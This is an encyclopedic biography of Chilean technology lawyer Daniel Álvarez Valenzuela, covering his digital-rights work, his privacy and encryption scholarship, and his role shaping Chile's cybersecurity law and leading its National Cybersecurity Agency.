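# Daniel Álvarez Valenzuela: Chilean technology lawyer, professor and cybersecurity official

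## Legal training, digital-rights work and the Universidad de Chile

Daniel Álvarez Valenzuela is a Chilean technology lawyer. He helped found Derechos Digitales, a Chilean NGO that works on digital rights, and he teaches copyright and privacy at the law faculty of the Universidad de Chile. He is more widely known for coordinating national cybersecurity policy under President Gabriel Boric and for becoming the first director of the National Cybersecurity Agency (Agencia Nacional de Ciberseguridad, ANCI) on 1 January 2025.

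### Education

He earned all his qualifications at the Universidad de Chile: a law degree, a diploma in computer law, a master's in public law and a doctorate. The university's *Academics* page gives no years for them, but his publications help date them. By 2004 he was a researcher at the faculty's technology-law centre, and he published *Inviolabilidad de las comunicaciones electrónicas*, an article on the secrecy of electronic communications, under that affiliation. He had his master's by 2015, when he wrote an *Editorial* for the law journal he ran. He signed an article in December 2018 as a doctoral student and another in early 2020 as a doctoral candidate, so he received the doctorate after that. His doctorate was on encryption, and in 2019 he gave the title of the research as "The tension between public security and privacy: the case of communications encryption".

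### Derechos Digitales and the culture council

Derechos Digitales grew out of the same technology-law centre, which was long called the Centro de Estudios en Derecho Informático (CEDI). Alberto Cerda, a colleague there, told the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) that most of the founders were academics or students at the centre. The university's bureaucracy kept them from responding in time to political debates about internet regulation, so they set up their own organisation.

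Accounts of the founding of Derechos Digitales differ. Cerda dates it to 2003, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Claudio Ruiz* profile credits Ruiz, another early member, with founding it that year. In *The challenge of building the future of human rights* (2025), Derechos Digitales dates its formal founding to June 2005 and calls Álvarez "the founder and then-director". An informal group formed in 2003 probably became a legal entity in 2005 with Álvarez as its head. "Co-founder" therefore fits these accounts better than "founder".

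The group wanted people to be able to access and share culture, science and news online without technical or legal barriers. It promoted free software, whose code anyone may use and change, and adapted the Creative Commons licences for Chile. These licences let authors permit copying in advance, on stated conditions, instead of reserving every right. In May 2005, Álvarez wrote that the internet could give ordinary citizens the same opportunities for free expression as large economic groups, and that intellectual property acted as a "gag" on that freedom. Derechos Digitales now places the text in a Latin American tradition of campaigns against censorship and media monopolies.

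Its big early campaign came in 2007, when the government of Michelle Bachelet proposed a copyright reform. The bill would implement a free trade agreement with the United States that pushed Chile towards stricter copyright, but it would also widen the exceptions for access to knowledge and culture. Derechos Digitales supplied legal expertise to the librarians, public universities and independent publishers who backed the bill. Its public slogan, "I am not a criminal", was meant to make legislators see that without reform their own children could end up in jail. A second campaign, "Fair treatment for all", explained the law. The reform passed, and Ruiz told APC that many lawmakers borrowed the second campaign's arguments and examples on the day they approved it, though he was a campaigner describing his own success.

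It is doubtful how much of this was Álvarez's work. According to a biography by Digitally Connected, from 2005 to 2010 he was legal adviser to the minister who presided over the National Council for Culture and the Arts. He therefore worked inside the government during most of the fight over its bill, and Cerda and Ruiz do not mention him in their account of the campaign. The biography does not describe his duties, but the post fits his specialism in "cultural legislation", which the university lists alongside copyright and privacy.

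### The technology-law centre and its journal

The centre predates the activism. *Acerca del Centro de Estudios en Derecho Informático* (Pessó Stoulman, 2012) dates it to October 1988 and describes it as the first attempt by a Latin American law faculty to study how computing affects legal work. Pessó coordinated the centre during an overhaul that began in 2010. Several researchers, including Pessó, were hired through a public competition and joined a team that already included Cerda and Álvarez. The centre also renamed its master's degree, from the law of "informatics and telecommunications" to "law and new technologies".

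The centre had published eight issues of the *Revista Chilena de Derecho Informático* over five years, with nearly a hundred articles, case comments and reviews, and the country's highest courts often cited it. In 2012 Álvarez and his colleagues closed it and opened the *Revista Chilena de Derecho y Tecnología*, with him as general editor. He wrote in *Acerca de la Revista Chilena de Derecho y Tecnología* (2012) that "computer law" no longer covered the relation between law and technological development, because so many of the tools, systems and networks involved lay outside computing. Pessó's list of subjects for the new journal reflects this wider scope, running from domain names and data protection to digital television, nanotechnology and genetic resources.

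The journal changed its rules as well as its title. Two outside reviewers would assess each article, with neither author nor reviewer knowing the other's name, and the journal would accept no articles from the centre's own academics, researchers or assistants. Álvarez wanted the journal listed in the major academic indexes, which accept only journals that meet their standards. Scopus, SciELO Chile and a Web of Science index now list it. The ban applied to Álvarez too, so he could write editorials for the journal but had to publish his research articles elsewhere.

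He is an assistant professor and the centre's academic coordinator, a post he already had in 2019. He has taught undergraduate courses on copyright and new technologies and on privacy and technologies, as well as classes in the master's programme. He also supervises theses, and he and Cerda supervised Fredes Ziliani's *La colision de los derechos de acceso a la informacion publica* (2024). His name also appears in the university repository's citation for *Internet y las fuentes de acceso público a datos personales* (2013), a thesis on whether the internet counts as a public source of personal data. He was almost certainly its adviser and not its author, because it was written for a first law degree and he was already a professor in 2012.

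### Private communications as a separate right

Much of his scholarship starts from the fact that Article 19 of Chile's 1980 Constitution protects private life and private communications in separate clauses, the fourth and the fifth. Álvarez thinks it is a mistake to treat the protection of communications as a special case of the protection of private life, and he explained why in *Privacidad en línea en la jurisprudencia constitucional chilena* (2018).

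Part of the argument is historical. Chilean constitutions protected letters from the early nineteenth century, while a general right to private life appeared only in 1980, so the older protection did not grow out of the newer one. Earlier constitutions mentioned letters, and later telegrams, but the current one covers every form of private communication. Álvarez infers that it protects the act of communicating, whatever the medium. He defines a communication as private when the sender has chosen who will receive it, so even a message with trivial content is fully protected.

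The Constitutional Court applied something close to this definition in cases about email. The Council for Transparency had ordered the release of emails that certain public authorities sent and received in office, and the court held that emails are private communications covered by the fifth clause. Álvarez welcomed the rulings, but they also show a difficulty with his definition. If content is irrelevant, an official's message about public business starts with the same protection as a message to a friend, and anyone who cares a good deal about access to public information will want to dispute that.

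In the few cases on messages sent through social networks, judges had refused protection on grounds Álvarez considered formalistic. On web browsing, a majority of the Constitutional Court considered internet use part of a person's private life, even though the network is an open space. He expanded the core argument into a short book, *La inviolabilidad de las comunicaciones privadas electrónicas en el derecho constitucional chileno* (2019).

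Chilean jurists disagree about what "private life" covers. Álvarez defines it as the areas of a person's life that the person or the law keeps beyond the knowledge or reach of other people and the State. He includes decisions about one's own body, which brings his definition close to the American idea of privacy as personal autonomy. Corral Talciani, an earlier writer on the subject, denies that the right can have that meaning. Barros leaves autonomy off his list of protected interests, and Álvarez criticizes him for barely explaining why.

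### Five rights as one system

In *El sistema constitucional de protección de la privacidad en el derecho chileno*, Álvarez argues that the Constitution contains five privacy rights that work as a system. They cover private life, personal data, the home, private communications and private documents.

His example is a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Signal. The exchange is a private communication. The metadata, which records who wrote to whom, how often and for how long, is part of that exchange, but it also falls under private life because it reveals a person's preferences. The right over personal data applies too, since a computer can process the metadata to infer sensitive facts. The backup on the phone counts as a private document because Chilean law treats electronic documents as equivalent to paper ones.

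In his view, it follows that the rights together protect more than each would alone, and that an authority that wants to intrude must meet the constitutional conditions for every right it touches. A 2018 amendment made data protection an explicit constitutional right, and Álvarez concludes that only a statute can regulate it. Surveillance by cameras, balloons and drones usually relies on rules that rank below statutes, and he warns that those rules could be unconstitutional. Similarly, he argues that using a device to spy on a house should count as an intrusion even if no one enters, since otherwise each new device would narrow the home's protection.

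This was a proposal for how judges should interpret the Constitution, written shortly before a plebiscite on replacing it, scheduled for April 2020. The protection it proposed went well beyond what the courts had granted. His 2018 survey had shown that they refused some online messages even a single protection.

### Encryption

Encryption is a hard case for the theory because it protects every message, including those a court has lawful grounds to read. In *Algunos aspectos jurídicos del cifrado de comunicaciones* (2019), Álvarez treats it as a technical layer of protection that prevents strangers from opening messages the law already forbids them to open. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys, so even the company that carries the message cannot read it.

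In a criminal trial, the accused might rely on the right against self-incrimination to defend the use of encryption, but the victim can reasonably expect the State, which alone has the power to punish, to have all the available evidence. Chilean law had no direct rules on encryption, and there were no judgments about it. But the government's National Cybersecurity Policy favoured end-to-end encryption and ruled out forcing companies to build in "backdoors", hidden ways around the protection.

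Other countries had not settled the matter either. In the United States, there was some agreement that writing and publishing encryption code counts as free speech, but scholars disagreed about whether the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches covers the use of encryption. France's National Assembly rejected by one vote a proposal to make companies guarantee access for investigators. Germany chose to improve its agencies' own technical means instead of demanding backdoors, which tend to weaken security.

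Álvarez argues that how to weigh public security against privacy depends on whether constitutional law treats public security as a collective good, an implied fundamental right or a legitimate interest of the State. As a working assumption, he follows the German legal theorist Robert Alexy in reading the right to privacy as broadly as possible and then letting other rights and collective goods limit it from outside. He does not go on to apply a proportionality test, which would weigh the harm of a restriction against its benefits, because he thinks the legal nature of public security must be settled first. He leaves the solution to later work.

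The article describes the conflict without resolving it, but at the end Álvarez endorses a condition proposed by the Brazilian scholar Jacqueline de Souza Abreu that, before regulating encryption, a State needs evidence of how much it hampers investigations and an assessment of the risks to cybersecurity and human rights. In practice, this puts the burden on whoever wants the restriction. Álvarez cites the FBI director's 2017 figure of more than seven thousand devices that the bureau could not open, but that figure doesn't show how many investigations failed as a result.

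### Towards cybersecurity

By then he was writing about cybersecurity as a separate subject. He and Francisco Vera wrote the chapter on cybersecurity and human rights in Del Campo's *Hacia una Internet libre de censura II* (2017). His *Agenda legislativa sobre ciberseguridad en Chile* (2018) described a growing number of attacks on banks and large data processors and an uneven response from governments in the region.

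While Congress was debating a bill to replace the 1993 computer-crime law, Álvarez and Alejandro Hevia, a colleague at the university, wrote an editorial urging it to keep a clause protecting security researchers (Álvarez-Valenzuela and Hevia Angulo, 2020, *Protección legal para la búsqueda y la notificación de vulnerabilidades de ciberseguridad*). The clause would exempt researchers from criminal liability if they immediately reported any flaw they found in a system to the organisation responsible and, where appropriate, the authorities.

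They began from the premise that every computer system is insecure, since nobody yet knows how to build one that is secure from the start. Manufacturers often lack the means to find their own flaws and depend on outside researchers to find them. But searching for flaws can break laws against unauthorised access, and companies have used such laws to threaten people who report problems, often to protect their reputation. Researchers who expect a lawsuit have good reason to keep quiet, which leaves the flaw unfixed. Google, Microsoft and the Pentagon had instead chosen to work with outside researchers.

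The two conceded that explicit exemptions were rare in foreign law, so they relied on Dutch and American policy directives and on European studies that recommended legal protection. They also argued that Chile's security profession was young and inexperienced, and that a law that made its ordinary work risky could keep the market from developing.

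## National cybersecurity coordinator under President Boric

Álvarez became national cybersecurity coordinator in 2022, the first year of Gabriel Boric's presidency. The coordinator worked in the Interior Ministry and led the government's cybersecurity policy. The exact starting date is uncertain. Álvarez used the title in *Agenda gubernamental en ciberseguridad*, slides for a talk on 14 December 2022, which list the appointment of a coordinator among the government's completed actions. *Nueva normativa sobre ciberseguridad en Chile* (Arriagada Alvarado, 2024) gives him the title when quoting his comments on a computer-crime bill that became law in June 2022, but he may not have held it yet when he made them.

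He was still coordinator in late August 2024, according to headlines in ANCI's news archive. The decree *Nombra a don Daniel Álvarez Valenzuela como Director Nacional* (2025), published in the official gazette, Diario Oficial, made him director of ANCI from 1 January 2025, so he probably went straight from one job to the other.

### What the coordinator could do

The post originated in a 2018 presidential instruction as a transitional arrangement. According to a summary, *Instructivo Presidencial*, the coordinator worked under the Interior Ministry, and their only task was to organise the action plan to carry out the national cybersecurity policy. The instruction also required every public service to name a cybersecurity officer within ten working days, submit a risk assessment within sixty, and report all incidents to the government's response centre.

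This kind of instruction binds public services, not companies. The coordinator could bring officials together, prepare policy and argue for a law, but he couldn't set rules for banks or power companies, inspect them or fine them. Companies answered to their own regulators. *Ciberseguridad en Chile* (Ruggeroni Romero, 2023) lists separate cybersecurity rules for sectors including telecommunications, banks, insurers, pension funds and casinos.

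Even within the State, the duties were probably weaker than they looked. In 2022 Boric issued a decree requiring heads of public services to report incidents to the government's computer security incident response team (CSIRT). The 2018 instruction had already required this, which suggests that many had not complied.

Álvarez didn't run that team either. Servicio Civil, the agency that manages competitions for senior public posts, lists Cristian Bravo Lillo as the team's director from June 2023 to December 2024. The coordinator's work was mainly political and legislative.

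The State had arranged a credit of about US$100 million for security technology, half of it from the Inter-American Development Bank, so a shortage of money was not the main obstacle, at least on paper. But Manuel Monsalve, the undersecretary of the interior, told the Senate's finance committee in April 2023 that the government had spent almost none of the credit in 2021 and only about 5 billion pesos in 2022 (Senado de Chile, *Informe de la Comisión de Hacienda*, 2023).

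### The policy and the bill he inherited

Chile's national cybersecurity policy dated from April 2017. President Michelle Bachelet had promised a digital security strategy, and in 2015 her government set up an interministerial committee to write one. Ingrid Inda, who headed the Interior Ministry's network and computer security division, later recalled an open call to organisations, followed by a year of weekly meetings. In his slides, Álvarez credited the policy to Bachelet's government and did not claim a part in it.

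The policy set measures for 2017 and 2018 and goals for 2022. It had five aims: resilient infrastructure, protection of people's rights online, a culture of cybersecurity, cooperation and a national cybersecurity industry. The government CSIRT followed in March 2018.

The policy's measures included a general cybersecurity law, but five years passed before a president sent a bill to Congress. Sebastián Piñera signed *Proyecto de Ley Marco sobre Ciberseguridad e Infraestructura Crítica de la Información* (2022) on 2 March, days before leaving office, and the Senate received it on 15 March, after Boric had taken office.

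The new government chose to amend the existing bill rather than withdraw it and write its own. Álvarez told the finance committee that the government had kept the bill's structure because it considered cybersecurity a policy of the State, which should continue from one president to the next. The government also revived the interministerial committee, which was meeting again by September 2022, according to ANCI's *Noticias*.

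### Protecting people rather than computers

In the slides, Álvarez argued mainly that cybersecurity protects people and society, not computers. He said that public bodies and companies have a duty to protect the information people give them, and that people's rights, property and safety suffer when these organizations fail to act. He pointed to the pandemic, when attacks on financial institutions, public services, companies and individuals grew in number and sophistication.

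This was partly a restatement, since the 2017 policy already had people's rights as one of its five aims and Boric's programme had promised to direct the policy towards fundamental rights. Álvarez added a list of changes to the bill that would give the idea legal effect. The new institutions would have to protect and promote a "right to computer security". The changes would also add two principles, one on responsible response to attacks and one on equality and non-discrimination, and protect ethical hacking, the search for security flaws in order to get them fixed.

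Much of this became part of the Framework Law. The law defines cybersecurity as preserving the confidentiality and integrity of information and the availability of networks in order to protect "people, society, organisations or nations". ANCI must promote respect for the right to computer security, and article 35 requires it to safeguard private life and personal data. Organisations that give ANCI information about an incident at its request must anonymise personal data where possible. The law also kept the principle of responsible response, which forbids anyone responding to an attack from carrying out or supporting offensive operations.

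The right is narrower than its name suggests. Arriagada Alvarado summarises it as everyone's right to adopt the technical security measures they consider necessary. On a natural reading, this covers encryption, the subject of Álvarez's doctorate. It does not entitle anyone to have a hospital or bank keep their data secure. The law pursues that aim through duties that ANCI enforces on organisations.

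The law's eight principles do not name equality and non-discrimination. The nearest equivalent requires the State to give special protection to systems holding information about groups that suffer more cyberattacks than others. This duty is narrower, though perhaps easier to apply.

### The 2023–2028 policy

The government was also preparing a successor to the 2017 policy. In February 2023, Inda told a citizens' group that there had been no new forums with civil society since the first policy, according to Subsecretaría del Interior's *Acta Grupo Tematico Ciberseguridad* (2023). The drafting of the second policy partly answered that complaint, as it included two public consultations in which more than 1,000 people from different regions took part.

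The interministerial committee presented its proposal in May 2023, and the government approved the policy by decree later that year. Its five objectives are resilient infrastructure, people's rights, a culture of cybersecurity, national and international coordination, and support for industry and research. Ruggeroni Romero observes that these largely continue those of the 2017 policy. The new policy adds a set of four concerns that every measure must address: gender parity and the protection of children, older people and the environment. The last three are the clearest additions, since the 2017 policy already included gender.

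These additions fit Álvarez's emphasis on people, but they would have practical effect only through an action plan, which the government was to publish separately. The plan had still not appeared when Ruggeroni Romero updated her overview in November 2024. This is a significant gap in his record as coordinator, since the 2018 instruction had given the post the task of organising the policy's action plan. The new law gave ANCI a role in such plans, which may explain some of the delay.

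### The bill in Congress

According to *Descripción y síntesis de la ley N° 21.663, Ley Marco de Ciberseguridad* (Soto Martínez, 2024), the Senate approved the bill in general on 18 October 2022 and sent it to a joint sitting of its defence and public security committees for detailed work. The Senate approved the resulting text on 26 April 2023. The Chamber of Deputies passed an amended version on 12 December 2023, and the Senate accepted every amendment the same day.

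The largest change was in who the law would cover. Piñera's bill applied to public bodies and to private ones that counted as "critical information infrastructure". Álvarez thought this phrase drew attention to physical installations, when the emphasis should be on digital services. The government replaced it with two categories, essential services and operators of vital importance (OIVs).

When Senator Edwards asked for examples at the finance committee session of 25 April 2023, Álvarez used the electricity sector. The whole sector is an essential service, but it includes both large hydroelectric companies and small solar and wind plants. The authorities would have to identify which of these the country could not function without and designate them as OIVs. He thought the model's main advantage was that the list could change as new operators became important.

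Edwards also asked what a company could do if it disagreed with an agency that wrote the rules, enforced them and imposed the fines. Álvarez answered that the company could ask the agency to reconsider and then challenge the decision in a court of appeal. He said the bill set out the penalty procedure in more detail than comparable laws and barred punishing anyone twice for the same conduct. Companies would still depend on the courts for a review independent of the agency.

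The original bill had separate response teams for the nation, the government, individual sectors and defence. Álvarez argued that Chile lacked the people to staff so many teams, citing a shortfall of about 38,000 specialists a year. The government therefore simplified the structure, proposing a single national CSIRT to coordinate and supervise any others.

The other senators on record at the session supported the bill. Kenneth Pugh praised the joint committees for drawing on NIS2, the European Union's recent directive on network security, and on Belgian rules, but he wanted some of the new institutions outside Santiago, preferably in Valparaíso. The final law put ANCI's headquarters in Santiago and allowed it to open regional offices. José Miguel Insulza wanted the bill passed faster, complaining that Chile had joined the international cybercrime convention and passed a computer-crime law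 before creating a cybersecurity agency, which he considered the wrong order.

Business had access to Álvarez outside Congress through his seat on the advisory committee for a national cybersecurity roadmap. Centro de Innovación UC, an innovation centre at the Universidad Católica, produced the roadmap with Microsoft Chile. The committee's other members included executives from the copper company Codelco, the telecommunications company Entel and the bank BCI, as well as Senator Pugh.

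The law leaves Congress, the courts, the Central Bank, the public prosecutor and several other autonomous bodies outside ANCI's supervision, although they must protect their own systems and agree on ways to report incidents. This exclusion matters because the government's presentation to senators had listed an attack on the judiciary among the reasons for legislating. The Constitutional Court made the last change in *Sentencia Rol 15.043-23 CPR* (2024), striking out a paragraph that would have treated such a body as an ordinary sector regulator whenever it also regulated a sector. The court did so to protect these bodies' constitutional autonomy. Boric signed the law on 26 March 2024, and it appeared in the Diario Oficial on 8 April as *Ley Marco de Ciberseguridad* (2024).

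### What the Framework Law requires

In December 2022 the government said it wanted the bill to cover the entire public and private sectors, with duties that varied by risk and size. The final law is narrower and covers providers of essential services. These include the state administration, holders of public-service concessions and private firms in listed fields such as fuel, water, telecommunications, digital services, transport, banking, health care and pharmaceuticals. ANCI can add other services if their disruption could cause serious harm.

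ANCI may designate a provider as an OIV if its service depends on networks and computer systems and an interruption would have a significant impact on public order, the supply of essential services or the work of the State. A private company outside the essential services can also become an OIV if it meets both conditions and has, for example, a critical role in supplying the population. ANCI must review the list of OIVs every three years, after a public consultation.

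Every organisation covered must take permanent measures to prevent, report and resolve incidents and follow ANCI's standards. OIVs must also run a continuous security management system, record what they do under it, prepare certified continuity plans, hold regular exercises, train staff and appoint a cybersecurity delegate to deal with ANCI.

All of them must report incidents with significant effects to the national CSIRT. An incident is significant if it could interrupt an essential service or harm people's health or physical safety, or if it affects systems containing personal data. Because the last criterion could cover many minor incidents, the law adds tests of scale, such as the number of people affected and how long the incident lasts.

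Fines depend on the seriousness of the breach, up to 20,000 monthly tax units (an inflation-linked unit in Chilean law), or 40,000 for an OIV. A sector regulator may enforce its own rules instead if they have at least equivalent effect. ANCI and the regulators must consult each other before issuing general rules that affect the other's field.

Arriagada Alvarado saw a risk of overlap with the data protection agency that Congress was creating at the same time. A company that loses personal data would have to report the same incident to both agencies, and both could impose penalties. The law addresses this only through a general principle of coordination, which will help only if the two agencies agree on the limits of their authority.

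### Security researchers

Civil society's sharpest criticism concerned ethical hacking. The 2022 computer-crime law punished all unauthorised access to a system and exempted researchers only if they had the owner's express permission. Arriagada Alvarado points out that this exemption added nothing, because access with permission was already legal. Álvarez told the joint Senate committees that, since the law took effect, public bodies had stopped looking for flaws and sending reports to the government CSIRT.

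The Framework Law repealed that clause and created a real but narrow exemption. Researchers may enter state systems without the operator's permission, but they still need consent for any other system. They must also be on ANCI's register, notify the agency beforehand, report the access and any flaws immediately, go no further than necessary to prove that a flaw exists, and not disclose the flaw publicly. They may not use malicious code, social engineering or anything that could block a service or alter data.

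The clause Álvarez had defended in his 2020 editorial required only prompt reporting. During the debate on the computer-crime law, he had also criticised the proposed text of the Framework Law for hindering researchers and ignoring how they work. The final version is open to similar criticism, though it gave researchers more than they had before.

Arriagada Alvarado objected mainly to a further condition, that researchers comply with any other requirements ANCI sets for disclosing flaws responsibly. She argued that the exemption could not take effect until ANCI had issued those requirements, and that an agency's rules should not determine whether someone has committed a crime. She was not a hostile critic, since she was an assistant at Álvarez's own technology-law centre and was writing for Derechos Digitales.

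## First director of the National Cybersecurity Agency

ANCI opened on 1 January 2025 with Álvarez as its director. He could now set rules, inspect and fine, which he had lacked the power to do as coordinator. The agency also advises the president and helps handle serious attacks. Legally, it is a specialised public service with its own assets and deals with the president through the Ministry of Public Security.

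The fullest account of the first year is a speech Álvarez gave to officials, diplomats and business associations at the end of December 2025. In the speech, which ANCI published, he said the agency had achieved three things the Framework Law could not work without: a functioning agency, a secure system for reporting incidents and a first list of OIVs. Official documents support his claim about the list, but much of the rest relies on his own statements.

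### Setting up the agency

ANCI had 44 professionals and specialists in a deputy directorate and four divisions: the national CSIRT, legal affairs, outreach, and administration and finance. They set up the agency during a government reorganisation, as the law creating the Ministry of Public Security took effect only in April 2025. The ministry and ANCI share a building and some digital infrastructure.

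The agency relied partly on money from outside its own budget. The national plan against organised crime paid for advanced technology. A loan from the Inter-American Development Bank helped pay for incident response, the agency's platforms and public participation in choosing the OIVs. The loan was probably the credit that the government had barely used in 2021 and 2022.

Álvarez also had to deal with the bodies that Congress had left outside ANCI's supervision. The Senate, the Constitutional Court and the judiciary each signed an agreement on reporting incidents and cooperating with the agency, giving it information it would otherwise lack. He hoped the other autonomous bodies would follow in 2026.

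Teaching took up much of the year. In March, Álvarez explained the agency's role to public officials and companies at the Chilean-British Chamber of Commerce, according to BritCham's *The National Cybersecurity Agency (ANCI) Charts Its Roadmap* (2025). By his count, more than 26,000 people had taken part in talks and courses by December, including over 800 who took a course on phishing and digital fraud that ANCI prepared with the Comptroller General's office and an industry alliance. Staff also spoke to more than 1,150 pupils in Santiago schools. These attendance figures don't show whether anyone's habits changed.

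ANCI was also helping to design a cybersecurity specialism for technical secondary schools, a slow way to address the shortage of specialists that Álvarez had described to senators in 2023. It signed agreements with two Spanish cybersecurity bodies and joined an EU-funded training project with twelve other Latin American and Caribbean countries.

### Reporting incidents

Since 1 March 2025, all providers of essential services, public and private, have had to report significant incidents. In *Alcances Ley Marco de Ciberseguridad*, a set of slides explaining the law, Álvarez Valenzuela listed incidents that interrupt services, harm people or put personal data at risk. He also listed damage to the confidentiality or integrity of computer assets or to the availability of a network or system, and unauthorised use of a system or entry to it. A hospital may therefore have to report a stolen staff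 password even if every machine keeps working.

Álvarez said the platform had to earn trust because organisations would send the State sensitive information about attacks on their systems. An all-women programming team built it in a few weeks. Users log in with ClaveÚnica, the State's digital identity, and then verify their identity a second way. According to Álvarez, no State system using ClaveÚnica had required this second step before. ANCI later recommended the second step for other critical State systems, and the financial regulator, the Comisión para el Mercado Financiero (CMF), announced it for some of its own.

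The system also had to suit both organisations with specialist teams and the latest technology and the many municipalities that have neither. ANCI therefore classifies incidents by their visible effects, without asking for technical detail. For example, a municipal employee could report that files had become unreadable without knowing which program had encrypted them. This should bring in reports that organisations would otherwise delay or never send. But it probably works less well for quiet attacks, such as an intruder copying files for months, because ordinary users would notice little.

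By the end of December, 3,258 institutions had registered and ANCI had received more than 400 reports. In *Primer Balance Anual*, the slides for his speech, Álvarez Valenzuela attributed 41% of the reports to compromised accounts. He also counted 18 cases of ransomware, in which attackers typically lock an organisation's data and demand payment, and called ransomware the most serious problem. He concluded that the main risks were still basic, such as phishing and poor handling of passwords. ANCI promoted nine basic practices as a minimum standard for everyone.

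Until 2024 the government's response team had seen only the public sector, so reports from companies were a gain. Álvarez overstated it when he said that Chile had a comprehensive view of its cyber risk for the first time. The total comes to about one report for every eight registered institutions in ten months, and it doesn't separate organisations that had no incidents from those that failed to notice or report them. Registration was probably incomplete too. ANCI counted 59,804 companies in digital services alone when it prepared the OIV list, although it did not treat that as the exact number the law covered.

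### Choosing the operators of vital importance

Álvarez opened the designation procedure on 30 May 2025 by signing ANCI's resolution *Inicia primer procedimiento de calificación de OIV*, which set out two stages. The first covered electricity, telecommunications, digital services, finance, health, state companies and the state administration. The second would begin on 30 November and cover fuel, water, transport, social security, postal services and pharmaceuticals.

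As ANCI (2025) explained in the resolution approving the first list, staff began with the law's two conditions: dependence on networks and computer systems, and significant impact if the service failed. They then judged the impact more closely by asking:

- how many people a failure would affect, and how critical those users were
- whether other providers could take over without interruption
- whether the organisation was the only provider
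- whether other essential services depended on it
- how important it was to its sector, the economy and the State

ANCI reviewed about 60,000 institutions and published a provisional list of 1,712 in September. After a month of public consultation and a review of objections from the organisations themselves, it cut the list to 915 in December. Álvarez gave this breakdown in his speech:

| Sector | OIVs on the final list | Share of the sector's institutions |
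|---|---:|---:|
| Energy | 147 | 17% |
| Telecommunications | 29 | 3.8% |
| Digital services | 413 | 0.7% |
| Finance | 34 | 18% |
| Health | 114 | 26.9% |
| State companies | 20 | 69% |
| State administration | 158 | 51% |

Digital companies make up 45% of the list, even though ANCI chose fewer than 1% of them. No regulator had covered the sector before, so ANCI had to identify its companies from tax records, public purchasing data and information from essential services about their suppliers. It identified thirteen critical services, including hosting, security monitoring, cloud management and advanced electronic signatures, and gave priority to companies that sold any of them to the State. An attack on one such supplier can spread to all its customers. The large share of digital companies matches the emphasis on digital services that Álvarez had argued for in Congress.

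For electricity, ANCI could use existing technical ratings. It included transmission and distribution companies because their customers have few or no alternatives. It included generators only if they mattered to keeping the grid stable, protecting it, or restoring power after a blackout. The list, based on each company's role in the grid, includes several solar companies.

ANCI left the regional governments and all 345 municipalities off the OIV list, partly because it lacked the resources to assess such varied bodies. Municipalities must still report incidents, but they don't have the extra duties of an OIV. Álvarez also used them as an example of organisations without the necessary people or technology. Giving them duties they could not meet might have achieved little, but ANCI did not base their exclusion on a finding that their services were unimportant.

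### The dispute over dependence

The consultation drew support as well as complaints. In ANCI's *Resumen ejecutivo Consulta Pública del Proceso de Calificación de Operadores*, the agency's own summary, respondents backed the designation of banks, telecommunications companies and the firms that run software for municipalities. Others wanted particular organisations removed:

- Haemodialysis did not depend critically on computers, some respondents argued, so a failure would be a nuisance but would not stop treatment.
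- Small electricity companies could disappear without a noticeable effect on the national supply.
- Small life insurers already answered to the CMF, and a second set of rules would burden them without a proportionate benefit.
- Software resellers did not control whether an online service stayed up, since that was the job of the company that owned the software.

Respondents also asked ANCI to phase in the duties, match them to each organisation's importance and agree with other regulators on which existing rules were equivalent. Critics of the law had already raised a similar concern about overlapping regulators.

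In his speech, Álvarez replied to the argument about dependence by saying that many interested parties had understood the criterion in different ways, and that it covers confidentiality and integrity as well as availability. Availability means that a system works when people need it, confidentiality that only authorised people can see the information, and integrity that nobody has altered or destroyed it without permission. On this view, a clinic that can treat people during an outage may still depend on its computers to keep patients' records secret.

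His reading fits the law's definition of cybersecurity, which includes all three properties. But almost every organisation now keeps confidential information on a computer, so almost all would meet the first condition, dependence. The choice of OIVs would then rest almost entirely on the second condition, significant impact. The objectors' narrower reading would let the dependence condition exclude some organisations, but it ignores leaks that harm people without disrupting the service.

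ANCI did not apply the broad reading consistently. In its resolution, it adopted that reading and considered whether an organisation could provide its service securely without the system. Yet it removed dialysis centres, clinical laboratories, imaging centres and other smaller health providers after they showed that they could keep operating without a network and without affecting larger institutions. That evidence mainly concerned availability. A laboratory's test results can be as sensitive as a hospital's, and ANCI did not explain why the risk of a leak mattered less for smaller providers. It may have thought that a leak from one laboratory would do too little damage to count, but that would be a finding about impact rather than dependence.

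Financial companies also had some success. Of the insurers on the list, ANCI kept only life insurers with a substantial market share. It removed the payment card issuers because customers had other ways to pay.

ANCI (2026) repeated the broad reading it had used for the first list in the July 2026 resolution that completed the second stage, after receiving 179 comments from the organisations concerned. The second list has 239 institutions, including some from sectors that ANCI had already assessed, according to *ANCI Approves the Final List of Operators of Vital Importance* (2026), a note by the Chilean law firm Carey.

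### Limits and criticism

Álvarez's top priorities for 2026 were more staff for ANCI and bigger cybersecurity budgets in the public and private sectors. The first list of OIVs alone had about twenty for each agency employee. In late December, ANCI issued instructions on how OIVs should limit the spread of an incident and how they should appoint cybersecurity delegates, the latter in *Instrucción General N° 3* (2025). Álvarez mentioned no inspections or fines in his speech, so the agency seems to have spent most of its first year writing rules and working out whom they covered.

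The interministerial committee had by then settled the action plan that was still missing in late 2024, but the government had not yet carried it out. The law's advisory council was still waiting for the president to formally appoint its six members before it could start work.

*David Mellafe Z*, a profile at the Chilean investigative outlet CIPER, quotes a harsher judgement from June 2026. Mellafe, an independent security researcher, wrote that if regulated organisations had a gap of 98%, the cybersecurity statute was optional in practice. In his headline, he described the State's digital territory as having 915 doors, only 16 of them with a doorbell. He seems to have been measuring whether outsiders could report a problem. That is only one part of security, but it is relevant to a cause Álvarez had defended since 2020, because researchers who find a flaw need someone to tell.

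Álvarez also cited international rankings as evidence of progress. The Inter-American Development Bank and the Organization of American States had placed Chile first among 30 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, and an Estonian index, the National Cyber Security Index, had ranked it 19th in the world with a score of 85%. *De la normativa a la estrategia* (Amigo, 2026), an analysis for the Chilean think tank AthenaLab, reports that Chile was 25th in the same index by March 2026, up from 53rd in 2023. Both positions may have been correct when cited, and the lower rank may reflect improvement in other countries rather than worse security in Chile. The rise since 2023 is large on either figure, but the index gives credit for things like governance, which a country can improve by passing a law and opening an agency. Álvarez said that the main challenge was to put policies into practice.

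Amigo credits Chile with building sound institutions but thinks complying with rules is no longer enough. He distinguishes a policy, which sets general principles, from a strategy, which sets priorities against specific threats, sets operational goals and directs the State's resources towards them. He thinks Chile has a policy but still needs a strategy as part of its wider national security planning.

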